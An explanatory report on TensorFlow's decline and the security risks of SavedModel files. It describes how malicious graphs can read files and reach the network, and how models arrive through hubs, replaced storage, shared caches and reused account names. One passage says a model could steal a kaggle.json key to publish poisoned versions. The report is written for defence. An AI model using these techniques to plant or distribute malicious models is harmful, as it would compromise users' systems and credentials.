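# TensorFlow's decline and the security risk of SavedModel files

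## What is a SavedModel, and why is loading one a security decision?

TensorFlow is an open-source framework, released by Google in 2015, for building, training and running machine-learning models. SavedModel is its native format for storing trained models on disk. Developers usually write TensorFlow models in Python, but the servers and devices that later run them often have neither Python nor the developer's source code. A SavedModel is a directory that contains both the model's computation and its trained parameters, so another machine can run the model without the original code. That machine is then executing a program that a stranger may have written.

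Keras is a high-level interface for defining and training neural networks. It was developed alongside TensorFlow, and since version 3 it can also run on JAX or PyTorch. Most new research and most openly released models use PyTorch, which began at Facebook and now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation. JAX is Google's library for fast numerical computing on specialised chips. Some TensorFlow work is moving to JAX. For example, *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Gronbach, 2026) presents a system of AI agents for converting TensorFlow models to JAX.

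TensorFlow's developers recommend Keras's own file format for models made of Keras layers, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). SavedModel is for deployment, for work with raw TensorFlow objects, and for environments without Python.

### Inside the directory

A typical SavedModel has this layout, with the parts that TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*, the official guide, describes:

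```
my_model/
  1/
    saved_model.pb
    fingerprint.pb
    variables/
      variables.index
      variables.data-00000-of-00001
    assets/
    assets.extra/
```

The program is in saved_model.pb. This file is a protocol buffer, a compact binary encoding for structured data, and it describes a graph, which is a set of operations and the data passing between them. A very small graph might take an input, multiply it by a stored matrix and return the result. TensorFlow creates the graph by tracing, which means it runs the developer's Python function with stand-in inputs and records each operation. It saves this record but not the Python code. In one of the guide's examples, a function saved for a single number still works after loading but raises an error when the user passes it a list, because TensorFlow no longer has the Python code it would need to trace a second version.

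The same file contains the signatures. A signature is a named entry point with a declared input and output (a batch of images in, a score for each label out). Server software uses the name, usually `serving_default`, to pick the function to call. Ellis (2021), in *A Tour of SavedModel Signatures*, follows such a call through the file. It first reaches a small wrapper function, which then calls the function that the developer wrote. A signature describes only what goes in and what comes out, so a function that also opens a file can have exactly the same signature as one that does not.

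The variables folder holds the trained numbers, as an index and one or more data files. The assets folder holds files that the graph needs, typically a vocabulary, the text file a language model uses to turn words into numbers. TensorFlow ignores assets.extra, where publishers can leave information for users. The last file, fingerprint.pb, holds several 64-bit hashes, short numbers that TensorFlow computes from the model's contents to identify it.

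The folder name "1" is a version number. TensorFlow Serving, Google's server program for loading SavedModels and answering prediction requests, uses these numbers to find the newest copy.

### What happens at loading, and what happens at prediction

The reference page for TensorFlow's loading function, *tf.saved_model.load*, gives an example in which a user loads a model, picks serving_default from it and calls the result like any other Python function. Loading the model and calling the function are separate steps. During loading, as Ellis describes, TensorFlow registers the stored function definitions with the runtime (the software that loads and executes the model) and builds callable functions from them. The loader also restores the numbers from the variables folder and finds the current location of the assets. During prediction, the user's program passes data to one of the functions,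 and the runtime executes that function's operations.

TensorFlow's example for *tf.saved_model.Asset* is a harmless case of a graph that reads a file. The developer writes a function that takes no input and whose only step is to read a text file, file.txt, and return its contents. When the developer saves the model, TensorFlow copies file.txt into the assets folder. The developer then deletes the original and moves the whole directory somewhere else. The function still works after loading because the loader has pointed it at the copy in assets. The file-reading operation is in the graph the whole time and runs when the user calls the function.

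Loading a SavedModel can run part of the supplier's graph before anyone asks for a prediction, so it is not a safe moment for inspection. Some operations have to run early. A vocabulary table, for example, is useless until something fills it, and TensorFlow's developers note in their description of the format that assets exist for operations that need outside files for initialisation. For models in the older TensorFlow 1 style, the loader source code that TensorFlow (2019) published restores the variables, passes the asset paths to an initialisation function stored in the model, and runs that function automatically.

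Security researchers describe the timing of these attacks differently, though the attacks they demonstrate mostly run during prediction, also called inference. JFrog, a company that scans software for malicious content, classes the danger as "Model Load" in *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators*, but its examples put the harmful step in a function that runs only when somebody calls the model. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports tests of four malicious TensorFlow models, all of which showed the harmful behaviour during inference.

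This is little comfort to users, who load models in order to run them. A check that begins by loading the model is not entirely safe either. JFrog's suggested inspection script calls TensorFlow's ordinary loading function and lists the file operations only afterwards, when any initialisation function would already have run. Users therefore have to decide whether they trust a model before they load it.

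### What a graph can reach

Most operations in a TensorFlow graph are arithmetic, but some read files, write files, list the contents of folders or call Python code. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested which of these survive in a SavedModel. The operation that calls Python code did not persist in the saved graph, so it could not be used to run arbitrary Python. The file operations survived and worked on files outside the model's directory. *My model is malware to you* (2025), a systematic study of TensorFlow's operations by Zhu and colleagues, showed that a shared model could use legitimate operations to access the network as well as the file system.

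Such an operation proves little by itself. JFrog points out that many legitimate models read files, often input data at a path the user supplies, so an inspector has to check which file the operation would open. A graph can also name a custom operation, which is not part of standard TensorFlow. *PAIT TF 300*, an entry in the security company Palo Alto Networks' catalogue of model threats, covers SavedModels with such unknown operations and recommends treating the format as "packaged code".

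The damage a malicious graph can do depends on the process that runs it. An earlier version of TensorFlow's security policy warned that a graph may use files and the network, and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. A model run in a locked-down account with no network access can do little, but the same model run in an engineer's own account may be able to read that engineer's passwords and keys. On a shared server, other customers are also at risk, because anyone who supplies a model can execute code inside the service that handles everyone's requests.

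TensorFlow's developers are blunter in the current policy: "Using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code." They tell users who need to run such models to do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and privileges available to a program. They reason that the available operations are powerful enough that users should assume the worst, and say there is currently no good way to detect a malicious model.

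The warning also applies, with some qualifications, to the values of a model's variables. If a graph builds a file path from text stored in its variables, someone who replaces only the variables can change which file the graph opens.

When HiddenLayer reported its findings to Google in 2023, Google declined to track them as a security bug and repeated its advice to use a sandbox. This is consistent with treating a model as a program. If a model is a program, one that writes a file is no more a flaw in TensorFlow than a Python script that writes a file is a flaw in Python. HiddenLayer objected that many people will not run other people's models in a sandbox, and that a sandbox may itself contain something worth stealing, such as training data. Digregorio and colleagues complain more broadly that most frameworks and hubs deal with the danger only in part and often leave the rest to the user.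 Both sides have a point, because TensorFlow could hardly remove its file operations without breaking legitimate models, but a warning in a policy document protects only the people who read it and can act on it.

### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's general format for storing objects, and PyTorch users have long used it to save models. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call functions. Malicious code can therefore run while the file loads, before anyone uses the model. PyTorch now has a restricted mode that accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values.

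A safetensors file contains only the weights and a description of them (names, number types, dimensions), with no program. The user gets the code that defines the model from somewhere else. The format is now mainstream in PyTorch, and the PyTorch Foundation lists it among its projects on the site where *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reviews their progress. Digregorio and colleagues describe weights-only storage as shifting the trust problem. A user who gets the separate code from an unverified source is still running a stranger's program.

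SavedModel falls between the two. Digregorio and colleagues class it as a data-based format because it describes the model's structure and does not store Python code objects, but they also note that it allows arbitrary code execution by design. The risk comes from the wide range of things TensorFlow lets a graph do, rather than from the use of a graph itself. ONNX, an exchange format that works across frameworks, also stores a graph, but normally restricts it to a limited set of predefined machine-learning operations, which makes arbitrary code execution unlikely.

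### How a bad SavedModel reaches a victim

The most obvious route is a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle Models from which people and programs download trained models. An attacker uploads a model under a plausible name and waits for someone to download it. Digregorio and colleagues also consider private delivery by email or cloud storage, where the victim still has to choose to load a file from outside. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads, though the main campaign used GGUF, a format for running language models locally, rather than SavedModel.

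An attacker can also replace a model in the organisation's own storage, without anyone downloading anything. If a server takes its models from a folder, anyone who can write to that folder can choose what the server runs, and the version numbers that make routine updates easy would also make a false update look routine. The fingerprint file gives little protection if it is stored beside the model, because an intruder who can change one can change the other. The organisation would need to keep a trusted copy elsewhere. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) describes attacks on MLflow, software that many teams use to track and store their models, in which hackers stole credentials and other secrets. Stolen credentials may give intruders access to the storage where models are kept, which would be a step towards replacing one.

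The remaining route is a crafted file that exploits a flaw in the runtime. Such a file can work without any file or network operation, by containing values that some ordinary operation mishandles, so that the runtime crashes or, in worse cases, corrupts its own memory. TensorFlow's *Releases* lists such errors in its 2022 notes for version 2.7.4, including a crash in the operation that changes an array's shape and a write beyond the proper bounds of memory in TensorFlow Lite, the edition for small devices. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in the public record of software vulnerabilities.

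The flaw may lie in a layer above TensorFlow. Before version 3.13.2, released in January 2026, a Keras component could load an outside SavedModel while ignoring safe mode, a setting meant to block unsafe content. An attacker's graph could then run when the user invoked the Keras model.

A crafted file still has to arrive somehow, through a hub or through storage, so the routes overlap. The remedies differ, though. An update can repair a flaw in the runtime, while no security fix will stop a graph from using a file operation in the way TensorFlow's developers intended. (They count memory errors as security issues only when a benign production model can trigger them.)

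### New downloads and installed models

TensorFlow's decline affects these routes unevenly, and the reason is a difference between two quantities. New downloads are the SavedModels that enter an organisation from outside in a given period. Installed models are the ones it already stores or runs. The two are connected by simple bookkeeping:

installed at the end of the year = installed at the start + new downloads + the organisation's own exports − retirements

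Suppose a hypothetical company has 40 installed SavedModels, exports none of its own and retires three a year. Over three years, its new downloads fall by two thirds, from 12 to 8 to 4. The number of installed models still grows by more than a third, to 49, then 54, then 55. It will fall only when the company retires more models than it downloads.

Google's present policy could well lead organisations to keep their working SavedModels but avoid the format in new projects. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Kuppala and Witcher (2026) announced that work on TensorFlow and TensorFlow Serving would from then on be limited to security and bug fixes, dependency updates and the review of critical fixes from outside contributors. They promised continued stability for production but recommended Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch for new work in generative AI.

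Fewer new downloads mean fewer chances for an attack through a hub. But a company that last downloaded a SavedModel in 2021 is still at risk if its server reads from the same folder, because an intruder could replace the model there. A bad model downloaded earlier would also remain in place. HiddenLayer's researchers built an image model that leaked a file's contents only in response to particular images. Such a model could answer ordinary requests for years without giving its owner a reason to inspect it.

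## How far has TensorFlow declined, and in which uses?

TensorFlow has lost the most ground in new work. PyTorch leads in research papers, has overtaken TensorFlow in Kaggle notebooks, and is now the only framework that Hugging Face's main model library supports. TensorFlow's position in production is much less clear, because there is no reliable public count of the TensorFlow models that companies run.

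### Research papers

There is surprisingly little evidence on how many research papers use TensorFlow. Lorica's *One simple graphic researchers love PyTorch and TensorFlow* charts an early count from RISELab, a computer science laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Its researchers searched the full text of papers on arXiv, a public archive where scientists post their work, and counted those that mention each framework. This method overcounts use, because a paper that runs its experiments in PyTorch and compares the results with an older TensorFlow system is counted for both frameworks.

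*A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) looks at a narrower group, papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that specified a framework, and finds PyTorch in the lead. TensorFlow was still slightly ahead in industry in the 2023 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The paper concludes that both frameworks are widely used, but often in different communities.

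The NeurIPS figure leaves out every paper that names no framework, which can greatly affect PyTorch's share. If 400 of a conference's 1,000 papers name a framework and 320 of those name PyTorch, its share is 80% of the papers that name a framework but only 32% of all papers, and the frameworks used in the other 600 are unknown. Both counts support the view that PyTorch leads in research, but neither reaches the end of 2025, so they give no current percentage for TensorFlow. Even a perfect count of papers would be a poor guide to the number of new SavedModels, because many experiments never produce a model that others can download.

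### Notebooks on Kaggle

The evidence on developer use is better dated. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) analyses 5,357,315 notebooks (documents that mix program code with its results) from Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions and teaching. It searches the code for import lines, which show the packages a program uses. TensorFlow has more imports than torch, the import name for PyTorch, over the whole period since 2015, but the plot over time shows torch overtaking TensorFlow since late 2023.

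The two results are compatible because the all-time total includes the years in which TensorFlow dominated. The total alone therefore understates TensorFlow's decline.

Kaggle's users are largely learners and competitors, so their habits may differ from those of engineers who maintain systems at banks or hospitals. Import lines are also an imperfect measure. People copy and adapt each other's notebooks, so one popular tutorial can add many imports, and a program that imports only Keras may be running TensorFlow underneath. These problems make the exact date of the crossover uncertain, but they are unlikely to have produced the whole trend.

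### Models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, has grown so fast that a framework's share of it is hard to interpret. In August 2024, Casey, Damian and colleagues retrieved records for 996,939 model repositories, the online folders that each hold a published model and its documentation (*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, 2025). On 28 February 2026, Wu, Yang and colleagues found 2,669,509, almost 2.7 times as many (*Learning From the Best*, 2026).

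Growth this large can shrink TensorFlow's share even if no TensorFlow model disappears. If the hub had held a hypothetical 10,000 TensorFlow models on both dates, their share would have fallen from 1% to 0.37%.

Neither study breaks its total down by framework. Wu and colleagues recorded whether each model's description names a software library, but only as a yes-or-no feature for predicting popularity. The hub's own review of the year (Hugging Face, 2026) also gives no figures by framework. Counting the hub's library tags would help, but one repository can have tags for several frameworks, and a TensorFlow tag does not show that the files inside are a SavedModel.

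Such a count would also give an abandoned upload the same weight as a model that thousands of people use. Wu and colleagues found 967,002 repositories that were at least 180 days old and at least 300 MiB, of which only 66,909 (about 7%) had two or more likes. Hugging Face reports that about half of its models have fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. A small number of popular models could therefore put TensorFlow's share of downloads well above or well below its share of repositories.

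The strongest evidence of decline on the hub is Hugging Face's decision in December 2025 to end support for TensorFlow in its Transformers library. The library defines more than 400 model architectures, which users combine with downloaded weights, and it offered many of the older ones in TensorFlow as well as PyTorch. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), published on 1 December with the first release candidate of version 5, announced that support would end for both TensorFlow and Flax, a neural-network library built on JAX, leaving PyTorch as the "sole backend". Hugging Face also said it was working with partners to keep its models compatible with JAX, but it announced no similar effort for TensorFlow.

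This matters because many people get their models through Transformers. According to Hugging Face, the hub holds more than 750,000 sets of trained weights that work with the library, which is installed more than three million times a day, often by automated systems rather than people. The library's developers have added one to three new models a week for five years. From version 5 on, anyone who wants to use a new model in TensorFlow has to convert it or write the TensorFlow code themselves.

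These numbers overstate the effect on SavedModels, because Transformers normally stored TensorFlow weights in HDF5, a general format for numerical data, and exported a SavedModel only when the user asked for one. The decision also leaves existing TensorFlow files on the hub, and a company can keep using them with version 4 of the library. It would then be running an old version of Transformers, with any flaws left unfixed in it.

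### Production use and "market leader" figures

The evidence is weakest for production use. Lorica also reports an early survey, *AI Adoption in the Enterprise*, with more than 1,300 respondents. About half used TensorFlow or scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical methods, and a third used PyTorch or Keras. Lorica's summary gives no separate figure for TensorFlow, and the survey predates most of the shift to PyTorch.

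IT Brand Pulse's more recent *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026) names TensorFlow as market leader, with 37.8% of votes against 31.9% for PyTorch. These are votes for a brand, so they don't necessarily contradict the decline. A manager may vote for TensorFlow because the name is familiar while the company's engineers work in PyTorch. In the same survey, PyTorch came first for innovation, with 45.0%.

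Market share is hard to define for free software, because there are no sales to add up and a company that runs both frameworks does not fit into percentages that must sum to 100. IT Brand Pulse also expects its product categories to look very different next year, which would make trends across editions hard to follow.

Claims that favour PyTorch are no better as measurements. *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a set of slides for a PyTorch conference in April 2026, calls PyTorch "the #1 ML framework". Van Greunen directs PyTorch engineering at Meta, and Basile and Ko lead a project at Google to run PyTorch on Google's chips, so all three have an interest in the claim. Another ranking from within about a month of the slides put TensorFlow first, and neither ranking was based on a count of models in use.

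Individual cases can at least show that TensorFlow has not disappeared. *Package tensorflow 2.21.0*, from the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, lists builds of the latest version for two processor families and several compilers. CERN therefore still makes TensorFlow available to its scientists, though the listing does not show how many of them run it. Other organisations keep production systems on TensorFlow for their own reasons.

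### Google's statement of March 2026

Google set out its present policy on 6 March 2026, when it released TensorFlow 2.21. Kuppala and Witcher present the change as a response to users who had asked for quicker bug fixes and more timely dependency updates (a dependency is other software that TensorFlow needs in order to run). Google was increasing its resources for this work, they wrote, and would from then on "exclusively focus" on the following:

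- Security and bug fixes. Google is increasing its efforts to deal quickly with security vulnerabilities and critical bugs, and will release minor and patch versions as required.
- Dependency updates. Google will release minor versions when updated dependencies require them, including new releases of Python.
- Community contributions. Google will continue to review and accept relevant critical bug fixes from the open-source community.

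The commitments cover ten named projects:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| TF.data | Loading data and feeding it to a model |
| TensorFlow Serving | Answering prediction requests with SavedModels |
| TFX | Building production pipelines, from raw data to deployed model |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | Finding errors and anomalies in data |
| TensorFlow Transform | Preparing data the same way for training and prediction |
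| TensorFlow Model Analysis | Evaluating trained models |
| TensorFlow Recommenders | Building recommendation systems |
| TensorFlow Text | Processing text inside a graph |
| TensorBoard | Displaying the progress of training |
| TensorFlow Quantum | Combining machine learning with quantum computing |

TensorFlow Hub, the library and collection through which many users obtained SavedModels, is not on the list. Nor is TensorFlow.js, which runs models in web browsers, or TensorFlow Probability, which is for statistical modelling. Kuppala and Witcher do not explain why, so it would be wrong to conclude that Google has abandoned all three, but their statement includes no promise to users of those projects. According to a separate note, TensorFlow Lite has become LiteRT and is in active development on its own.

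Kuppala and Witcher recommend Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch only for new work in generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. Their recommendation does not strictly apply to a team training a small model to detect fraud, for example. Still, the work Google promises on TensorFlow does not include new features, and a team choosing a framework today is likely to notice.

The statement is fairly good news for owners of old SavedModels, if Google has kept its promise. Google promises more security work than before, and the statement covers TensorFlow Serving, the program that many of these owners use. But it sets no end date and does not say how long each older version will receive fixes, which an organisation would need to know before deciding to stay on one.

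Parts of TensorFlow had started to move elsewhere before March. In the release post for version 2.20, TensorFlow (2025) referred readers to Keras's own website for news of Keras and announced that LiteRT would replace TensorFlow Lite's code. It also warned that the package connecting TensorFlow to Google's cloud storage, which became optional, had recently received "limited support" and might not be available for newer versions of Python.

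Releases have also become less frequent. Version 2.20 came out on 13 August 2025 and version 2.21 almost seven months later, on 6 March 2026, according to CERN's copy of the Python package index, which lists no later finished version. Google does not appear to have revised its policy by early December.

Slower releases are expected under a policy of maintenance and do not mean that work has stopped. In *CPython 3.14 Free-Threaded TensorFlow Support*, for example, an outside developer describes a series of fixes for a new mode of Python that can run several threads at the same time. The developer has submitted fixes to TensorFlow and related projects such as LiteRT.

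### PyTorch on Google's own chips

Google's hardware used to give some teams a reason to stay with Google's frameworks. Its TPUs (tensor processing units) are chips designed for machine learning, and developers have long associated them with TensorFlow and JAX. PyTorch has been able to run on them since 2020 through an add-on called PyTorch/XLA. However, Simpson (2026) explains in *Introducing TorchTPU* that developers had to alter their source code to mark the parts for compilation, and that compilation was slow. The add-on also lacked PyTorch's usual "eager" mode, in which each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it.

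Google's replacement is TorchTPU, which it began developing with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *TorchTPU*, a post on Google's developer blog, on 7 April 2026, and the open-source project was announced on 20 October. In the simplest case, a developer only has to change `.to("cuda")`, which sends a model to an Nvidia chip, to `.to("tpu")`. Reaching the TPU's full speed may take more work. TorchTPU is still in development, but some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it in production for training and inference.

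The TorchTPU team reports testing its software on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The top 200 account for about half of all downloads, so the test probably covered most of what people download from the site. The list includes older designs that many people once ran in TensorFlow, such as BERT for text and ResNet for images. Teams can now get these models in PyTorch and run them on Google's own chips.

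TorchTPU therefore weakens one of the remaining reasons to start a project in TensorFlow. The effect is probably modest, because JAX already ran well on TPUs and Google already recommended it. TorchTPU does not affect the TensorFlow copies of BERT or ResNet that companies installed years ago.

### New releases and running models

All of these changes concern the supply of new models. The number of old models still running depends mainly on how quickly their owners retire them, and supply figures contain almost no information about that. If an organisation adds no new SavedModels and retires a constant fraction *r* of those it has each year, then after *t* years:

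models still running = models at the start × (1 − *r*)^*t*

If no new SavedModels were deployed and owners retired 5% of the remaining ones each year, about 774 of every 1,000 now running would still be running after five years. If owners retired 30% a year, only about 168 would be. No new models arrive in either case, but the lower retirement rate leaves more than four times as many old ones running. Without a measured retirement rate, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

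Public figures also miss many models. If a bank trains its own fraud detector, exports it as a SavedModel and never uploads it to a hub, the model won't appear in any count of repositories or downloads. Even for models on a hub, download counts don't measure how much a model is used. An engineer may download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, while an automated test may download the same model every night and never use it for real work.

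Activity on a hub fades quickly even for successful models. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A SavedModel from 2021 with no recent downloads may have no users left, or people may still use it every day through copies they made years ago.

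## What did the move from TensorFlow Hub to Kaggle Models change for people who download models?

People whose programs already used TensorFlow Hub may not have noticed its move to Kaggle Models. The same code fetches nearly all the same models, but from a different server. The move matters more to people looking for a new model, because Kaggle lets users publish models themselves, whereas TensorFlow Hub reviewed submissions first. Neither site appears to have publicly documented a check for malicious operations in SavedModels.

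### From March 2023 to March 2024

TensorFlow Hub consisted of a website, tfhub.dev, where Google and other publishers shared trained models, and a Python library, tensorflow_hub, that downloaded and loaded them. On 9 March 2023, Google first linked the site to Kaggle Models, a new service. Martins (2023) announced in *TensorFlow Hub ❤️ Kaggle* that all of the site's TensorFlow models, more than 2,300, were now available on Kaggle. The sample code for one of them, which recognises bird species by their sounds, still used the tensorflow_hub library, but with a Kaggle address.

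From 15 November 2023, links to the old TensorFlow Hub site, tfhub.dev, redirected to the matching pages on Kaggle. In its announcement, which did not mention security, TensorFlow told users that they did not have to rewrite any code, but recommended replacing the old links to make programs easier to maintain and debug.

On 18 March 2024, Google deleted the models that had not moved. The library's introductory page, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in its index of open-source projects, lists 16 of them and warns that nobody can retrieve them any longer:

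- ten NVIDIA models for industrial images, all based on a design called U-Net
- three speech-to-text models from Silero, for English, German and Spanish
- two models from Svampeatlas, a Danish project that records fungi
- one iNaturalist model, which turned images into lists of numbers for use in other models

Sixteen models are less than 1% of the 2,300 that Google had counted a year earlier, though the list may not be complete. Google's notice gives no reason why these models were not moved.

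### What happens when old code asks for a model

Suppose a program from 2021 calls `hub.load` with the address `tfhub.dev/google/spice/2`. SPICE is a Google model that estimates the pitch of a sound, and the 2 is its version number. TensorFlow's description of the download protocol, together with the redirect, gives the following sequence:

1. The library looks for the model in its cache, a local folder of earlier downloads. If the model is there, the library goes straight to step 5.
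2. If not, the library adds a request for a compressed copy to the address and contacts tfhub.dev.
3. The old site redirects the request to Kaggle, which sends its own copy of the model.
4. The library unpacks the download, which contains the SavedModel directory, and puts it in the cache.
5. TensorFlow loads the SavedModel. If the model has an initialisation function, TensorFlow may run it now.

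TensorFlow's description includes no step where the library checks the files against a known checksum or verifies a signature. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A signature also shows who approved the file. TensorFlow's *hub.resolve*, the reference page for the function that finds and downloads a model, lists only one argument, the model's address, so a programmer who knows the correct checksum cannot pass it to the function.

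The encrypted connection makes it hard for anyone to alter the files on their way from Kaggle, but it doesn't protect against a change that an intruder made on the server or a harmful graph that the publisher uploaded. The function also accepts the address of a compressed model on any other website, in which case the user depends entirely on that site.

A version number in a model's address gives users limited assurance about what they download. Without a number, they get the latest version. With one, the library treats the contents of that version as permanent and keeps its copy indefinitely. TensorFlow describes this permanence as an expectation about how sites behave, and mentions no test of whether a site has met it. In a later post about the machine-learning supply chain, Google's security team set a higher standard, calling users' ability to verify a model's integrity a first step towards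 trusting it (Google, 2025).

Once a machine has cached a model, it will go on using that copy even if somebody replaces the model on the server. This protects a machine that already has a good copy from a malicious replacement, but it also keeps a malicious first download in use.

According to TensorFlow's *Caching model downloads from TF Hub*, the default cache is a folder named tfhub_modules inside the computer's temporary folder. On Linux, all users of a machine normally share the temporary folder, so another user who creates tfhub_modules first might be able to plant a model there. Users can choose a permanent location instead, but the library never cleans it up automatically.

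Users can also turn the cache off and have TensorFlow read the model directly from Google's cloud storage. The program then depends on whatever that storage contains each time it loads the model.

Kaggle offers its own download library, kagglehub, for new code. The first download example in Kaggle's instructions fetches the latest version of a BERT-based model, so code copied from the example may download different files after the publisher updates the model. A model's address on Kaggle can include a version number, as the bird classifier's did, but the user has to add it.

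Logging in to Kaggle creates a further risk because Kaggle's instructions let users keep their username and secret key in kaggle.json, a file in a standard place in their home folder. A malicious SavedModel running under the same computer account could read that file and use a network operation to send it to an attacker. Because publishers can create models through Kaggle's programming interface, the attacker might be able to use the stolen key to publish a harmful version under the victim's name. Anyone who then requested the latest version would receive the harmful one.

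### Who can publish, and what the sites check

To publish a model on tfhub.dev, people had to propose a description of it through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, according to TensorFlow's guide *Submit a pull request*. Submissions went to review only after passing an automated check of the files' format. Newcomers needed a maintainer's permission to run this check, and the guide encouraged them to start with a small change, such as fixing a typo.

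This procedure gave reviewers a chance to notice a suspicious publisher and would have discouraged someone who wanted to upload hundreds of bad models. But it was a weak check on the models themselves, because the files under review were descriptions. A description saying that a model classifies flowers would not reveal a file operation hidden in the model's graph.

Kaggle at first controlled publishing even more tightly. Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks* (2023) describes Google as the only model contributor at the time. Outside publishers could then apply by email to an early-access programme. They had to supply a username, an organisation name and a profile picture, but the instructions don't require proof of identity. TensorFlow's *Publishing Process* still directs publishers to this programme, although Kaggle has since opened publishing much more widely.

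Kaggle opened model publishing to its users in January 2024. Constellation Research's *Kaggle launches Kaggle Models* (2024) reported that users could publish models in any framework, with up to 100 GB for each variation, through a button on the home page. They had to state the framework and the licence. Kaggle also planned to make it easier to publish without a review. Google's *Publish your Keras models on Kaggle and Hugging Face* describes how users upload a model under their own name and make it public on its settings tab.

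Kaggle had more than 12 million users in March 2023, so many more people could now publish a harmful model. The number of models grew less. *Models Are Codes* (2024) counted 5,932 on Kaggle on 6 July 2024, compared with 752,269 on Hugging Face. Kaggle's total was about two and a half times the 2,300 that TensorFlow Hub had in 2023, but the two figures may not be comparable, because Kaggle groups several variations under one model. The Kaggle figure also covers every framework, so it does not show how many new SavedModels were added.

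The new publishers on Kaggle add risk mainly for new downloads. A program that uses an old tfhub.dev address is largely unaffected because the address redirects to the original publisher's model, but someone who searches Kaggle for "flower classifier" can find a model from anyone.

The publisher's name can help a user choose a model if the site has checked that name. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) treats the badge as evidence of identity, not as a security audit. With such a badge, a user could confirm that a model comes from Google but would still have to trust Google's copy.

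Terms of use do little to protect people before they download a model. A site that bans harmful uploads can delete a model and close the publisher's account, but only after somebody notices the problem.

Digregorio and colleagues looked for documentation that Kaggle performs malware or pickle scanning on models and found none, though Kaggle may scan without announcing it. They conclude that Kaggle relies mainly on standard file formats and on the isolation of its notebooks, which run on Kaggle's own computers. Isolation protects people who try a model there, but not once they download it to a company server. Relying on standard formats also gives little protection here, because SavedModel is one of them.

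The move does not seem to have removed a known safeguard, because Digregorio and colleagues found no documented security measures on TensorFlow Hub either. But Nabeel and Starov (2025) report in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* that scanners on hubs such as Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub miss some stealthy uses of TensorFlow's file and network functions, which implies that TensorFlow Hub did have a scanner. On either account, a carefully built malicious SavedModel could have reached users.

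No published report appears to document a malicious SavedModel on TensorFlow Hub or Kaggle Models. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers have not studied either site much. *Models Are Codes*, for instance, is a study of malicious models on hubs, but it concentrated on Hugging Face.

### Reused account names

If a publisher deletes its account, an attacker may be able to impersonate it without breaking in. In 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described such an attack on Hugging Face, where programs request a model by the owner's name and the model's name. Once the owner had deleted the account, someone else could register the owner's name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Programs that still used the old address would then download the replacement.

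Kaggle's addresses also begin with the name of an owner, which can be a user or an organisation. Kaggle's API documentation calls this name the owner's "slug". Kaggle does not appear to have said publicly whether it lets a new user take the slug of a deleted account, so it is unclear whether the same attack would work there.

If Kaggle does reissue slugs, a version number would not stop the attack, because the new owner could also publish a version 1. Comparing the download's checksum with the original model's would reveal the switch. Google is an unlikely target because it has little reason to delete its account. A small research group that closes its account after a project ends is a more plausible target. An old tfhub.dev link to the group's model might then lead to the attacker's model.

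### Old code and the redirect

Programs that load models from tfhub.dev addresses now rely on the old site to redirect them to the right page on Kaggle, and this has failed at least a few times. ghaschel reported in *False positive CORS issue happening because hub is returning 404* that a face-detection program had suddenly stopped working because the redirect led to a missing Kaggle page. Users of ml5.js, a machine-learning library for web browsers, described a similar failure in a discussion started by hedlerhdm. One wrote that TensorFlow's developers had released a fix, but another later reported the problem again.

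These cases involved TensorFlow.js models in browsers, which are downloaded somewhat differently from SavedModels in Python. They still show that the redirect can break without warning. A broken link is mainly a nuisance, but a developer who needs a replacement quickly may be less careful about where it comes from.

A worse failure is possible in theory, because an attacker who took over the tfhub.dev domain could send any model to old programs that download from it, and the library has no documented way to detect this. There is no sign that Google intends to give up the domain, and TensorFlow's security policy still refers to it. But the danger will last as long as programs use the old addresses, which could be many years.

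Google's release listing, *tensorflow hub*, shows no version of the TensorFlow Hub library newer than 0.16.1, released on 30 January 2024, and Google's March 2026 maintenance promise does not cover the library. Cloudsmith's *tensorflow hub* lists no active CVEs for the package, so the lack of releases does not seem to have left a known flaw unfixed.

Compatibility may be the more immediate problem. Below TensorFlow's announcement of the move, one user reported that tensorflow_hub would not import alongside Keras 3. A team that runs into this error may stay on an older version of Keras and so miss later security fixes.

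### Deleted models and unofficial copies

A program that uses one of the deleted models can keep loading the copy in its cache. If that cache is in the temporary folder, the program may fail only after a restart clears the folder. The developer then has to find another copy, retrain the model or switch to a different one.

Another copy may be easy to find. TensorFlow's *Contribute* explains that other hubs could automatically mirror models from tfhub.dev if the terms allowed it, and users may have kept their own copies. Checking a copy is harder because the original is gone, and there is nothing to compare the copy with unless somebody saved the original or recorded its checksum.

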